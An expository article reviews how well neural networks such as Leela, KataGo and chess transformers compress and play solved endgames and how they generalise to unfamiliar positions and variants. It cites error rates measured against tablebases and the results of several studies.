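The main network had 1,233 parameters of 64 bits each, or 78,912 bits in all. After training on every position with White to move, it classified 95% of them correctly. A separately trained copy made only 51 errors on the 20,643 positions with the pawn on the a-file. In 42 of the misclassified positions, the result depends on whose move it is. Some errors occurred because the input lacked facts such as a pawn's right to advance two squares from its starting position.

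Haworth and Velliste point out that a program could store the network's errors in a separate list and check it before consulting the network, which would make the combination exact. But the list takes up more space than the network saves over a plain table. The table needs one bit for each of the 81,664 White-to-move positions in the training set. A 5% error rate leaves about 4,080 exceptions, and recording which positions they are takes roughly 23,400 bits, bringing the network and list together to about 102,000 bits. If 16 bits per parameter had given the same accuracy, the total would have been about 43,000 bits, or half the size of the table. Haworth and Velliste did not try to round or remove parameters, so their result leaves open how far a network could compress this ending.

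The networks also generalised poorly from small samples. After training on 125 positions with White to move, they correctly classified 74% to 82% of another 125. Calling every White-to-move position in the ending a win would be right 76.5% of the time. The networks did better with Black to move, classifying 82% to 90% correctly, compared with 58.4% for calling every position a win.

In *Deep Dive on Checkers Endgame Data*, Wang (2023) trained networks on the databases of the checkers program Chinook, to compare their compression with Chinook's own and to extract features that people could understand. According to the abstract, training on a small random part of a database was enough for high accuracy overall, and a one-move search improved the results further. A network that had only memorised its training positions would have failed on the rest, so checkers endings must contain regularities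 that a network can use, although high accuracy is not an exact solution. In *Chess Endgame News*, Haworth (2019) called for similar work on chess, in which researchers would train networks on single endings, test them against tablebases, and see whether people could infer rules of play from them.

### From "nobody has found one" to "none exists"

Almost no possible table of results has a short description, because a table of *n* wins and draws can take 2<sup>*n*</sup> forms, but there are fewer than 2<sup>*k*</sup> descriptions shorter than *k* bits. *Compressed Game Solving* (2024) notes this limit for arbitrary sets of positions but reports large savings on sets defined by a game, such as all positions that the first player wins within 20 plies (single moves by either side). The savings came from storing positions in a finite automaton, a kind of flow chart that reads a position piece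 by piece.

The counting argument has little bearing on chess, because a tablebase is far from an arbitrary table. A short program containing the rules of chess and the procedure for retrograde analysis can generate all 18.4 TB of the seven-piece tables. The open question is therefore whether every ending has a strategy that is both short and quick to use.

In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed that perfect play in a version of chess on an *n* × *n* board requires time that grows exponentially with *n*, so no single fast rule can play perfectly on boards of every size. Because the theorem is about how the time grows with *n*, it does not rule out a fast rule for the ordinary 8 × 8 board, or for any particular ending on it.

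The only remaining evidence is failed attempts to find a short strategy, and these can mislead. Garrido Merchán asked a language model to write the parameters of small game-playing networks directly, then counted how many positions still needed an entry in a table of exceptions. For two elementary chess endings, one with a rook and one with a queen, the only exact network was a complete table with an entry for every position. But Torres y Quevedo had won with a rook using a handful of rules, although not in the fewest possible moves.

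Wythoff's game gives an even clearer warning. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of two piles, or the same number from both, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Garrido Merchán's network for this game needed 890 exceptions per thousand positions, which makes the game look almost patternless. Mathematicians have known a short rule since 1907. The losing positions are the pairs

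$$\big(\lfloor k\varphi \rfloor,\ \lfloor k\varphi \rfloor + k\big), \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618, and the brackets mean rounding down. The first few are (0, 0), (1, 2), (3, 5) and (4, 7). Someone who looked only at tables of exceptions would be unlikely to think of the golden ratio. Garrido Merchán acknowledges that such counts are only upper bounds.

Haworth and Velliste give three possible reasons why automatic rule-finding had produced so little in chess endings: researchers used the wrong features, combined the right ones badly, or were looking for features that do not exist. We cannot tell which is correct from the evidence on two bishops against a knight or on the 549-move win. The failures are some evidence against short rules, because hand-written rules, logical clauses and neural networks all struggled with exceptions even in small endings.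 A short, exact rule for a seven-piece ending would be quite surprising, but nobody has ruled one out.

### Exact play and nearly exact play

Much of the disagreement comes from treating exact play and nearly exact play as one thing. Let *K*<sub>ε</sub> be the length of the shortest quick program that gives the right result in all but a fraction ε of *N* positions. For a table with two possible results, adding a list of the exceptions makes the program exact, so

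$$K_0 \lesssim K_\varepsilon + N\,H(\varepsilon), \qquad H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

where *N H*(ε) is roughly the number of bits needed to record where the exceptions are. Suppose that someone found a one-page rule that was right in 99% of seven-piece positions. It would still leave 4.2 trillion exceptions, and if these followed no pattern, marking them would take over 4 TB. The ending would have a one-page description for most purposes and a description of several terabytes for a perfectionist.

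How good a rule is also depends on which positions we count. In 2025, researchers built a partial eight-piece tablebase for the website Lichess, covering positions in which at least one pair of opposing pawns block each other's path. It holds only about 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but Lichess estimates that these make up about half of the eight-piece endings in real games. A strategy could therefore fail on most legal positions and still work well in actual play.

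Small error rates matter more in long wins. If each move had a 1% chance of spoiling the win, a player would complete a 45-move win about 64% of the time and a 66-move win about 52% of the time. Real errors are often less serious, since a move that only wastes time leaves the win intact. But a strategy also has to make progress, and a test on single moves may not measure this. Garrido Merchán's two chess networks handled an immediate tactic in 84.9% and 100% of cases, but succeeded in only 0.57% and 9.13% of cases when they had to play the endings out. A player with the same evaluation and a two-ply search beat the networks in every game.

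### Connect Four

A few rules combined with a search were enough to solve Connect Four, a game with about 4.5 trillion positions. Players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a line wins. In 1988 Victor Allis proved that the first player can force a win by starting in the middle column. His program, VICTOR, used a search and nine strategic rules, each of which he proved correct.

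Under the simplest rule, Claimeven, the second player answers each disc by dropping another directly on top of it. Since every column has six squares, the second player gets all the squares in rows 2, 4 and 6. The board has 69 possible lines of four. Every vertical or diagonal line crosses an even row, so the first player can complete none of them, nor any horizontal line in an even row. That leaves only the 12 horizontal lines in rows 1, 3 and 5, so this one-sentence rule blocks the other 57 lines in every position that can arise.

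The other eight rules deal with more particular situations, such as when a player needs only one of two open squares. From a given position, VICTOR searched for a set of rules that did not interfere with each other and together blocked all of the opponent's remaining lines. Finding such a set proved that the opponent could not win, so VICTOR did not need to examine further moves. Some of these proofs covered whole families of boards. For example, on any board with seven columns and an even number of rows, the second player can at least draw if the first player does not start in the middle.

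VICTOR's rules alone could not settle the opening position on the standard board, so the program searched ahead until it reached positions that they could settle. To play at normal speed, it also used a database of about half a million positions, or one for every nine million in the game. This combination of rules, search and stored positions always won when it moved first, although it did not need a best move for positions that its own play would avoid.

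## How accurately do learned engines play solved endgames?

Without search, a strong Leela network gives away a win or a draw in about one of every 430 four-piece positions where such a mistake is possible. With 400 simulations per move, it errs in about one of every 29,000. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) reports these figures, which come from comparing Leela's moves with endgame tablebases. Haque (2021), a master's thesis with the same title, gives more detail and adds a five-piece ending.

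### Positions and networks

Haque and colleagues generated every legal position in nine endings, keeping one from each set of positions that differ only by reflection, rotation or a swap of colours. They then looked up the result of every legal move and discarded positions in which all moves lead to the same result, since no move there can be a mistake.

Three of the endings have a pawn, a queen or a rook against a lone king. In the other six, each side has one piece besides its king and both sides have real winning chances. The five-piece ending is queen and rook against queen, which Haque chose for its difficulty. It has about 122 million distinct legal positions, so Haque tested a random 1% sample. Removing positions where no mistake was possible left 830,716.

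A move counted as an error if it changed the result under perfect play from a win to a draw or loss, or from a draw to a loss. A move that kept the win but delayed it counted as correct. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) uses the same definition for human games and finds that even the world's best players make errors at a non-trivial rate in positions with six or fewer pieces.

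Both networks came from T60, a series of convolutional Leela networks. The strong one had a self-play rating of 3062. The weak one was rated 1717 after only 60 updates from a random start. It was also somewhat smaller, so the difference between them is not due to training alone.

Leela's training may have used tablebases. In *TB Rescoring*, killrducky (2018) reports that the project tried replacing the results of self-play games with exact tablebase results once a game reached five pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *whats going on with training* (2019) describes a network that the project trained further with seven-piece tables and that won a major computer championship. It is unclear whether the T60 networks trained on tablebase results. If they did, some of their accuracy comes from exact results that self-play alone would not have provided, although the networks still had to fit those results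 into their parameters.

### Error rates

The table gives the number of errors in each ending.

| Ending | Positions | Weak, raw policy | Weak, 400 simulations | Strong, raw policy | Strong, 400 simulations | Strong, 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn v. lone king | 8,596 | 390 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen v. lone king | 20,743 | 109 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook v. lone king | 24,692 | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
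| Queen v. queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| Queen v. rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Rook v. rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn v. pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
| Pawn v. queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Pawn v. rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |

Across the six four-piece endings, the weak network's raw policy makes an error in 10.0% of positions and the strong network's in 0.23%. The weak network still errs in 0.39% of positions when it searches with 1,600 simulations, so the strong network without search plays better than the weak network with it. Most of the improvement therefore came from what the network learned.

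The strong raw policy has its highest error rate, 0.44%, in pawn-against-pawn endgames. Many pawn endings depend on zugzwang, where having to move is a disadvantage. *Impartial Games* (2022) reports that Leela generally evaluates such positions poorly.

In queen and rook against queen, the strong network's raw policy errs in 1.86% of positions. Search reduces this to 0.086% with 400 simulations and 0.028% with 1,600. Haque concludes that performance gets worse as the number of pieces rises. That is plausible, but the five-piece evidence comes from one ending, which was chosen because it is hard.

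In the five-piece endgame of queen and rook against queen, Leela's first choice is correct in 98% of the sampled positions. Self-play games rarely reach this endgame, so training can hardly have covered more than a small part of its 122 million positions. The result is therefore strong evidence against memorised positions as the main explanation for Leela's accuracy.

These tests give every legal position the same weight, so the error rate in real endgames could be higher or lower. They also examine one move at a time, and Haque leaves open how often Leela would run into the 50-move rule. Leela Chess Zero's *tablebase support and leela weirdness* (2018) describes an early version of the engine giving up material to reach a six-piece position that the tablebase listed as won, then failing to win it without the tablebase's help.

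### Is the network smaller than the tables?

The strong network is larger than the tables for the endings with three and four pieces, so it does not compress them on its own. It has 30 blocks, each with two layers of 3 × 3 filters connecting 384 channels, which gives

$$30 \times 2 \times 9 \times 384^2 \approx 80 \text{ million parameters}$$

or about 320 MB at 32 bits each. The Syzygy tables for every four-piece ending take up 4.3 MB. The network also has nearly four parameters for each of the 20.6 million four-piece positions in the test, so its size alone does not rule out memorisation of these endings.

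The comparison changes if we don't count the network's size, since the engine needs the network for the rest of the game anyway. The strong raw policy makes 47,581 errors in the four-piece endings. By the formula for exceptions in the previous section, recording where they occur would take about 60 KB, and storing a correct move for each would add about 30 KB. At Syzygy's average of 0.27 bits per position, a table for the same positions would take about 700 KB, although it would also give their results. So what the network has learned about chess makes a description of correct play in these endings several times shorter.

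With more pieces, the tables quickly outgrow the network. The seven-piece tables are more than 50,000 times its size, and the partial eight-piece tables that Lichess' *Op1* announced are 63 TiB. If Leela played those endings as accurately as it plays four-piece endings, it would be compressing the tables enormously, but Haque and colleagues did not test endings with that many pieces.

### Decision depth

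Haque and colleagues sorted positions by decision depth, measured in plies, to find out which ones cause errors. In a won position, decision depth is the number of plies to checkmate with best play by both sides. In a drawn position, it is the number of plies to checkmate after the losing move that delays checkmate longest.

In one of Haque's examples, White has a king on h6 and a queen on a7, and Black has a king on a1 and a queen on b5. Black is in check and has five legal moves. The two king moves draw. The other three block the check with the queen, but White's queen captures it and White goes on to checkmate. These three moves lose in 15, 15 and 17 plies, so the decision depth is 17.

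But Black needs to look only one ply ahead to see that the queen will be lost, so decision depth can be much greater than the calculation a decision requires. Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024) call decision depth "a rough measure of difficulty" in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*.

In queen against rook, the raw policy's error rate is highest at decision depths where the tablebase contains few positions. Some of these depths are shallow, with checkmate close, so errors do not simply increase with depth. The other four-piece endings and the five-piece sample show a similar relationship between error rate and number of positions. Draws in queen against rook are also rare, at about 3.5% of the ending, and the raw policy errs in 2.0% of the drawn positions in the test, compared with 0.15% of the wins.

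With 400 simulations, errors in queen against rook remain only at high decision depths and are no longer related to the number of positions. Haque, Husna and colleagues report that a small search removes all errors below a depth of 35, but in Haque's results for queen against queen and pawn against queen, a few shallow errors remain after the search.

Learned local patterns, with gaps where training supplied few examples, explain the raw policy's results better than calculation inside the network does, because calculation should work well at shallow depths. The errors that remain after search are consistent with limited calculation, but MCTS does that calculation, so these errors are weak evidence of what the network learned.

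However, Haque and colleagues did not measure how often each kind of position appeared in training. Their "sample size" at a given depth is the number of positions in the tablebase, and self-play can visit some of these far more often than others. Positions at an unusual depth may also be odd in ways that make them difficult for any player, and the deepest positions tend to be rare. To separate the effects of rarity and difficulty, researchers would have to count positions in the self-play games and compare common and rare ones at the same depth, which Haque and colleagues leave to future work.

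Haque also suggests checking whether Leela makes the same decision in symmetric positions. Without castling, the rules of chess stay the same when the board is reflected from left to right, so a general heuristic would give the mirrored move in the mirrored position, while patterns tied to particular squares might not.

### Two errors, move by move

One error comes from an ending of pawn against rook. White has a king on c4 and a pawn on c7, one step from promotion. Black has a king on a5 and a rook on b4, which is giving check. Kd3 and Kd5 both win, but Leela plays Kc3, which only draws:

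1. Kc3 Rb6. Black threatens to check on c6 and then take the pawn.
2. c8=Q Rc6+. If White's king moves away, the rook takes the queen.
3. Qxc6. Black's king has no legal move and is not in check, so the game is a draw by stalemate.

After Kd3 instead, a rook move to c6 would not give check. If White's queen took the rook there, Black's king could go to b4, so there would be no stalemate.

The strong network gives the position after Kc3 a value of 0.91, close to a certain win, and its policy network ranks the move first. Both outputs fit a rule that a pawn about to promote usually wins against a lone rook, with no exception for this arrangement of kings. We cannot tell from one position whether the rule is a general heuristic or a local pattern that is slightly too broad.

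The position has a decision depth of 59, probably because White still has to win with queen against rook after promoting. The drawing line is only five plies long, but Leela needs about 12,000 simulations to switch away from Kc3, because most of the positions it evaluates after that move look won and keep the move's average evaluation high.

Another error occurs in an ending with one pawn each. White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. White wins with d4 and only draws with Kb3. After d4, both pawns run:

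1. d4 g5
2. d5 g4
3. d6 g3
4. d7 g2
5. d8=Q g1=Q
6. Qd3+ Kc1
7. Qc3+ Kd1. If the king goes to b1 instead, Qb2 is checkmate.
8. Qa1+. The king has to leave the bottom row, and White's queen takes the one on g1.

The raw policy gives d4 a probability of 35.6%, slightly more than the 34.8% it gives Kb3. The value network rates both moves between 0.10 and 0.15, close to a draw. Searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations choose Kb3 instead. At about 2,200 simulations, the search begins to reach positions after the final check, which the network rates above 0.99. From 2,700 simulations, it plays d4.

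The network scores the position as clearly won once the final check is on the board, but fifteen plies earlier it scores the winning move and the drawing move almost the same. This could be because it has learned a local pattern for this kind of check, or because its internal look-ahead does not reach far enough.

Decision depth does not predict such failures well. In the longest win in queen and rook against queen, which takes 131 plies, Leela finds a winning move immediately, although two of the four legal moves win. In another position from the same ending, with a depth of 43, the raw policy is correct, but the search selects a drawing move between 37 and about 80,000 simulations.

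### Leela compared with Stockfish

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, a 2023 follow-up by Sadmine, Husna and Müller, tested both engines on 17 endings with three to five pieces. Stockfish combines alpha-beta search with a small four-layer neural network that evaluates positions. Leela's network is much deeper. Without search, Leela made errors in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, and Stockfish in 1.47% and 1.67%.

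Stockfish made fewer errors than Leela with three pieces and in most of the five-piece endings, while Leela did better in most of the four-piece ones. In bishop and knight against pawn, the hardest five-piece ending for both, Leela erred in 3.4% of winning positions and Stockfish in 4.3%. When Sadmine and colleagues gave both engines 400 nodes of search on positions from three four-piece endings, both improved greatly and Leela stayed ahead.

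The comparison without search may favour Stockfish. Its network does not assign probabilities to moves, so the engine presumably had to look one move ahead, which Leela's raw policy does not do.

Leela's raw policy made 173 errors in won positions with queen against a lone king, an ending in which the strong T60 network made none. This difference does not show that Leela became worse after 2021. Sadmine and colleagues do not name the Leela network they used, and they set both engines to a rating of 2850 because that was the highest setting Stockfish offered. They also included positions in which every move gives the same result, which should have made the test easier.

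Their analysis of endings in which Black has only a king and a pawn is more informative. Taking the pawn would leave Black with a lone king, so "capture the last pawn" is a useful general heuristic. In won positions with rook against pawn, their figures imply that Leela errs in about 0.14% of cases when White is attacking the pawn and 1.6% when the pawn is safe. We would expect this difference if Leela had learned to take such pawns, although positions with an attacked pawn may also just be easier. With queen and rook against pawn, the difference almost disappears, with error rates of about 1.0% and 1.3%. A player who applied the heuristic consistently should find this ending very easy, so how well Leela applies it seems to depend on which other pieces are on the board.

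No comparable test of Leela's newer transformers appears to have been published. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* tested BT4 on puzzles with a forced checkmate in one to five moves, but those puzzles measure tactics rather than endgame play. The newer raw policies are much stronger overall, so they probably make fewer endgame errors than the T60 network did in 2021.

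### Solved endgames in Go

Go also has endgames with exact solutions. Late in a game, the board can divide into separate regions, and combinatorial game theory, a branch of mathematics, gives each region a value. A program can then work out the best move without searching the whole board at once. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used such a program to test KataGo on 22 problems by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White moves first in each and wins by half a point with perfect play.

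KataGo's strong network chose a winning move in 58% of these problems without search and 74% with a search of 100 visits. On 126 positions from perfectly played endgames, it chose a winning move in 94% without search and 98% with search, but many of those positions had several winning moves. When KataGo played from those positions against the exact solver, using 500 visits per move, it kept the win in 90.8% of games.

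More search did not reliably help. As Husna and Müller increased the search from 100 to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate rose and then fell. In one problem, KataGo failed to find White's only winning move even with more than 200,000 visits. It estimated White's chance of winning at below 40% after every move it considered, including the winning one.

The endgame problems are unusually difficult because a tiny difference in value between two moves decides the game, which is less common in ordinary play. But KataGo also made mistakes in some simple endgames, especially those with long corridors of similar value. It often chose a simple capture that was worth slightly less than the best move. Capturing is a good general heuristic in Go, but KataGo had not learned the relative values of the moves precisely enough to choose another move when it was better.

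## Does playing strength carry over to positions and rules outside the training games?

The endgames in the previous section come up rarely in self-play, but they use ordinary pieces in ordinary numbers. Researchers have also tested networks on boards that never appeared in training and on games with different rules. Networks trained only on chess make legal moves in almost all positions, but the quality of those moves depends heavily on how much of the board resembles positions from training.

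### Keeping to the rules

AlphaZero and Leela cannot play an illegal move, because the program works out the legal moves itself and ignores any other moves the policy network suggests. To test what a network has learned about the rules, researchers need one that can play illegal moves.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of this kind, a transformer with 270 million parameters. It reads a position as a line of text and picks one of 1,968 conceivable moves, legal or not. It learned to copy Stockfish's preferred move in about 525 million positions from human games, taken from the collection that Ruoss and colleagues built for their own networks. Like those networks, it does not search and did not learn from self-play.

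Before training, Mészáros and colleagues removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. In standard chess these positions arise only when a pawn promotes, and they made up less than half a percent of the data. The researchers then used positions of these kinds as tests, along with starting positions with the back-rank pieces shuffled, and artificial boards with two kings, two to four white rooks and up to 15 white knights.

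| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, familiar material | 100% | 70.5% |
| Game positions, familiar material | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles, unfamiliar material | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions, too many pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions, two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% |
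| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

In a position with 30 legal moves, picking one of the 1,968 moves at random would give a legal move about 1.5% of the time, so even 90.2% on the boards crowded with knights is a strong result. But the network could have achieved it without a very abstract grasp of the rules. Training covered knights on every square of the board, so the network could have learned a knight's moves separately for each square and applied them to each of the 15 knights.

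The rule against exposing one's own king is harder to learn this way because it depends on several pieces at once. All four illegal moves in the puzzles with unfamiliar material broke this rule by moving a pinned piece, one that shields its king from attack. But 342 puzzles had a pinned piece on the board, and the network made legal moves in nearly all of them.

General-purpose language models have the same weakness and do far worse. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked several of them for the best move in positions with randomly placed pieces. Gemini 3 Flash, on its lowest reasoning setting, proposed an illegal move in 51.6% of them. GPT-5, with a moderate amount of reasoning, did so in about 12%. Depending on the model, between 57% and 97% of the illegal moves came in positions where the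 player was in check. Mészáros and colleagues used different positions, so the error rates are not directly comparable. Leela made no illegal moves on the same boards as the language models, but that is because of how the program works and is not evidence about its network.

### Choosing good moves with unfamiliar material

An extra queen or a second dark-squared bishop hardly affected the transformer's puzzle solving. Its first move matched Stockfish's in 67.7% of the puzzles with unfamiliar material and 70.5% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance with 1,000 puzzles in each set. It found the whole solution in 54.7% of the first set and 58.8% of the second. Training contained no position with such material, so memorised positions cannot explain these results. Local patterns can explain them, because a checkmate around a castled king usually looks the same whatever else a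 player has on the board.

Outside puzzles, the network's agreement with Stockfish drops from 56.3% to about 31% when the material is unfamiliar. Some of this drop may come from how agreement is measured, because a player with two queens often has dozens of winning moves, and the network gets no credit for choosing one that Stockfish ranks lower. Full agreement is not achievable even on familiar positions, because the training labels came from an older version of Stockfish with little search time, and Stockfish 17 chose the same move as the labels in only 63 of 100 positions.

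Mészáros and colleagues instead expect late positions to have fewer good moves, which should make agreement easier. If they are right, the drop in agreement is a real loss of skill. Counting how often the network's moves change the result of the game, as Haque and colleagues did with tablebases, would show which explanation is right.

On the boards crowded with knights and rooks, the network's choices look close to random. White has roughly 70 legal moves in a typical position, so a random player would pick Stockfish's first choice about 1.4% of the time and one of its ten best moves about 14% of the time. The network's rates were 2.0% and 13.8%. White is so far ahead on these boards that many of the other moves must win too, but the network's choices show no sign of favouring the fastest wins.

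### Chess960

Chess960 is a chess variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, the same for both sides. The king must start between the rooks and each player's bishops on opposite colours, which leaves 960 arrangements, including the normal one. The pieces move as usual and the aim is still checkmate. Players like the variant because memorised openings are useless in it, which also makes it a natural test of whether a system relies on memorised positions.

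Mészáros and colleagues ran a tournament between their transformer and five weakened levels of Stockfish (0 to 4). Each pair played 100 games. In standard chess, the transformer scored 61% and came third, behind levels 4 and 3. In Chess960, it scored 36% and came fifth, ahead of only level 0. Relative to the average of the Stockfish levels, its rating was nearly 240 Elo points lower.

The transformer's weaker play in Chess960 came after the opening moves, in middlegames where the pieces had developed from unusual squares. Full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides in those games, and the standard games began from known openings.

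On Lichess, however, the same network was rated 1571 in Chess960 and 1550 in standard chess, which suggests that it was no weaker in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues propose that the Lichess and Stockfish results differ because of the opponents. Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way in both games, whereas people also depend on familiar patterns and memorised openings. If the network and its human opponents all play worse in Chess960, its rating need not change.

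This explanation is plausible, but the two Lichess ratings are weak evidence for it because they come from different pools of players. The network's Chess960 rating of 1571 was higher than those of 42.9% of players, while its standard chess rating of 1550 was higher than those of 48.5%, so by that measure it did slightly worse in Chess960. People made up 57% of its opponents in Chess960 but only 14% in standard chess, where it mostly played other programs.

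The opponents in Chess960 were also far stronger, with an average rating of 2041 compared with 1572. The network lost 63% of its 100 Chess960 games and scored 30% overall. If all its opponents had been rated near 2041, that score would correspond to a rating of about 1890. The published rating of 1571 makes sense only if the opponents varied enormously in strength and the network mostly beat the weak ones and lost to the strong ones. A hundred such games can't determine a rating precisely, and the tournament is better evidence of how much strength the network lost.

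The network's opening moves suggest why it struggled. In the 959 shuffled positions, it opened with d4 or c4 72% of the time, compared with 28% for Stockfish. Stockfish advanced each of the eight pawns in at least 60 positions, since the best pawn to move depends on the pieces behind it. Advancing a central pawn is a reasonable general heuristic, and 88.8% of the network's moves were among Stockfish's ten best, while about half of random legal moves would be. But the network's choice depended little on how the back-rank pieces were arranged. That arrangement is always the same at the start of an ordinary chess game, so the network didn't have to account for it in training.

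### Horde

Horde changes the goal as well as the pieces. White has 36 pawns and no king, while Black has the usual pieces. White tries to checkmate Black, and Black wins by capturing everything White has. The two sides have similar chances, with Black winning 52% of games on Lichess.

The transformer played Horde badly, although nearly all its moves were legal (94.7% as White and 97.2% as Black). It came last in its Horde tournament, behind even the weakest level of Fairy-Stockfish, a version of Stockfish that supports chess variants. It won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (Mészáros and colleagues write that it won 76 as Black, but in their results table, 76 is the total for both colours.)

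The network had no training in Black's task in Horde, because the goal in every training game was to checkmate a king. Mészáros and colleagues report that it nonetheless played Black as though capturing pieces was an advantage. It won 45 games as Black and 31 as White, a difference too small to rely on. Still, capturing material is a general heuristic that also serves Black's new goal, whereas ordinary chess teaches little about handling White's 36 pawns.

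Horde is a rather unfair test of strategy, because nothing in the network's input indicates that the goal has changed. A person who had not been told the rules would look for the white king. The poor results show that most of the network's knowledge is tied to the aims and formations of standard chess, but it may still have general heuristics for standard chess.

### Leela with randomly placed pieces

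Pleiss and colleagues tested Leela mainly for comparison with the language models, but the result is relevant here because Leela learned through self-play. They used three sets of 500 positions. The first set contained familiar positions from openings that masters had reached at least 1,000 times. For the second, a program played ten random moves for each side from the normal starting position. For the third, it put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

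Leela lost an average of 25.10 centipawns per move across three sets of positions: known openings, positions reached by random moves, and positions with randomly placed pieces. Pleiss and colleagues give only a range for the separate sets, from 3.91 to 53.73, but they also report that every model did best on the known openings and worst on the randomly placed pieces. Leela therefore lost 3.91 centipawns per move in known openings and 53.73 with random placement, and the overall average implies about 17.7 after random moves. Gemini 3 Flash lost 14.0, 207.2 and 728.6 on the same three sets, with each illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000.

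Pleiss and colleagues measure generalisation by a ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{average loss in unfamiliar positions}}{\text{average loss in familiar positions}}$$

A ratio of 1 would mean that a player does as well on random boards as in known openings. Leela's ratio is 13.7, although it loses only half a pawn more per move on the random boards. The ratio is high because Leela's loss in known openings is so small. If that loss fell from 3.91 centipawns to 1, with no change on the random boards, the ratio would rise to 54.

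The same thing happened to GPT-5. More reasoning reduced its loss by 65% on the random boards and by 77% in familiar openings, so the ratio of the first loss to the second rose from 16 to 25. Pleiss and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning widens the relative gap. Their arithmetic is correct, but the ratio rose because GPT-5 improved more in familiar openings, not because it played worse on random boards.

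Placing pieces randomly also makes a position harder, regardless of whether it is familiar. The player to move was in check in 54% of the random positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones, and one side often had much more material. In one example, White was in check and had a pawn one step from promotion. Leela moved its king to safety and kept a large advantage. GPT-5 answered the check with a legal knight capture that let Black's queen stop the pawn. This lost 992 centipawns, a loss that few legal moves in a known opening would cause.

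Random play gives some idea of how much harder the random boards are than familiar openings. In familiar openings, GPT-5's legal moves with minimal reasoning lost 26 centipawns on average, roughly a quarter of what random legal moves lose, so random moves lose about 100. On the random boards, GPT-5's legal moves lost around 540 and were no better than random ones. Leela's losses are thus about 4% of a random mover's in familiar positions and 10% on the random boards. Leela still does worse on the random boards, but its losses relative to random play grow by a factor of less than three, while its losses in centipawns grow by a factor of nearly 14.

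All of these figures include search. Pleiss and colleagues gave Leela two seconds per move to limit its calculation, but even a short search often hides the network's mistakes, as it did in Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles. The full engine clearly copes with very strange positions, but Pleiss and colleagues didn't test the raw policy on its own, so it is unknown how well it would do.

### Moving one square

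Tic-tac-toe on a larger board is a cleaner test because it has a short winning strategy. *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (Tan and Motani, 2022) uses a 7 × 7 grid with a brick that blocks one square for both players. Whoever gets four in a row first wins, and if the board fills up without a winner, the second player wins. With correct play, the first player wins wherever the brick is.

A small AlphaZero system trained for two weeks with the brick always in the centre, on D4. Moving first, it won 100 games out of 100 against a strong conventional program, even without search. With the brick on E5, it lost all 100. Searches of 100 and 1,000 simulations per move made no difference. Results this uniform suggest that both players made nearly the same moves every time, so each set of 100 may contain only a few different games.

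The conventional program looks two plies ahead and scores each line of four squares using a table of about a dozen entries. It won from every brick position as first player, so AlphaZero failed at a game that can be won with a strategy about one page long.

The cause lies in what training could teach. AlphaZero's input has a separate grid that marks the brick. As long as the brick stayed on D4, this grid never changed, and nothing in the games distinguished "nobody can play on D4" from "nobody can play on the marked square". Tan and Motani then trained two more networks with the brick in varying places:

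| Brick in training | Wins with the brick on E5 | Wins over all 49 squares, 100 simulations | Wins over all 49 squares, 1,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | 0 of 100 | 28.4% | 74.3% |
| D3 or D4 | 100 of 100 | 62.4% | 84.7% |
| C3, D3 or D4 | 100 of 100 | 90.4% | 98.6% |

The row for D3 and D4 is the most informative because that network had not trained with the brick on the test square, E5. Tan and Motani added mirror images of every game to the training data, and E5 is a reflection of C3 but not of D3 or D4, so the network in the last row had probably trained on the test position itself. Training with the brick on just D3 and D4, plus their reflections, was enough for the network to win with the brick somewhere new, though it still lost more than a third of its games over the whole board.

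More search helped a lot on average, but not on E5. The network trained only on D4 won 28.4% of its games with 100 simulations and 74.3% with 1,000. Anyone who had tested it with 1,000 simulations on a few squares where it happened to do well would have thought it generalised well.

### Penrose positions

The physicist Roger Penrose proposed a chess position in which Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops, and White has only a king and four pawns. Most of Black's pieces are stuck behind the pawns. The bishops all stand on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. People usually see this quickly, but engines tend to evaluate the position as winning for Black because Black has more pieces.

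In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) collected 53 positions in which engines misjudge who is winning. The set includes two Penrose positions, variations on both, and other blocked positions. AlphaZero passed a position if its evaluation after a search was close to the true result. With a million simulations per position, it passed only 3.64% of the set.

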